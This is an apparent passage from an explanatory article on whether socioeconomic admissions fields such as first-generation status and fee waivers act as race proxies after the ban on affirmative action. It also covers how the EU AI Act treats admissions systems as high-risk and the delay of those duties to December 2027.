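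The court had declined to hear two similar cases in 2024. One was about a selective high school in Virginia (Chalkbeat, *Supreme Court will not hear case involving racial diversity*, 2024), and the other was about Boston's exam schools (Walsh, *High Court Won't Review School Admissions Policy That Sought to Boost Diversity*, 2024). A ruling for the Maryland parents could revive their lawsuit without prohibiting the use of school poverty levels. But colleges could then no longer rely on showing that no racial group is underrepresented among the students they admit.

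### The dispute over socioeconomic preferences

City Journal, a magazine of the conservative Manhattan Institute, argues forcefully against most of these fields. It says a college that wants to help poor students can use family income, and that adding facts that correlate with race, such as first-generation status, single-parent households or first language, reveals the college's real goal. The magazine also points to elite colleges that predicted large racial changes without affirmative action but then reported little change. Fagan raises the same suspicion more generally, asking how anyone can innocently use a field that correlates closely with race and does little to serve a lawful goal.

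Common App's figures weaken the argument for removing these fields. The waiver rates showed that first-generation status and having only one parent on the form are both useful signs of low income, whatever else they correlate with, and readers at most colleges don't see family income itself.

Defenders also argue that socioeconomic fields are poor tools for selecting by race. The 2022 study of Landscape, which Black Enterprise quotes, concluded that race and class are associated but "neither is an accurate proxy for the other." *Assessing the Potential Impact of a Nationwide Class-Based Affirmative Action System* (2015) found that socioeconomic preferences would not maintain racial diversity at top law schools, partly because most minority students there came from fairly affluent families.

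Some opponents of racial preferences support socioeconomic ones. Richard Kahlenberg was an expert witness for the group that won the 2023 case, yet he called the end of Landscape "unfortunate," according to TheGrio's *College Board quietly eliminates tool designed to find low-income, high-achieving students* (2025). Edward Blum, who founded that group, told The New York Times that any tool that lets colleges consider race by proxy is a legal risk.

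The defense is most convincing for a single measure that a college chose to gauge hardship. It is weaker for a combination of fields that software has tuned, because a college could use many weak cues to estimate race quite accurately. City Journal predicts that colleges will use AI to build such substitutes for Landscape.

Fagan proposes a test for these cases. If a model predicts a lawful goal equally well without a proxy, the institution should drop the proxy. Among equally accurate models, it should use the one whose fields contain the least information about the protected group. To search for better models, challengers would need data that colleges and lenders rarely give them. For a college looking for low-income applicants, the test would probably favor fee waivers over ZIP codes, since a waiver is a more direct sign of low income.

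### Admissions systems under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, classifies systems intended to determine admission to educational institutions as high-risk. Developers must manage risks, check their data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination, document the system, and make sure people can oversee it and override its results. Institutions that use such a system must assign trained staff to supervise it and tell applicants about its use, but the Act doesn't require either group to delete signs of family income.

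These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed in May 2026 on a new date of December 2, 2027.
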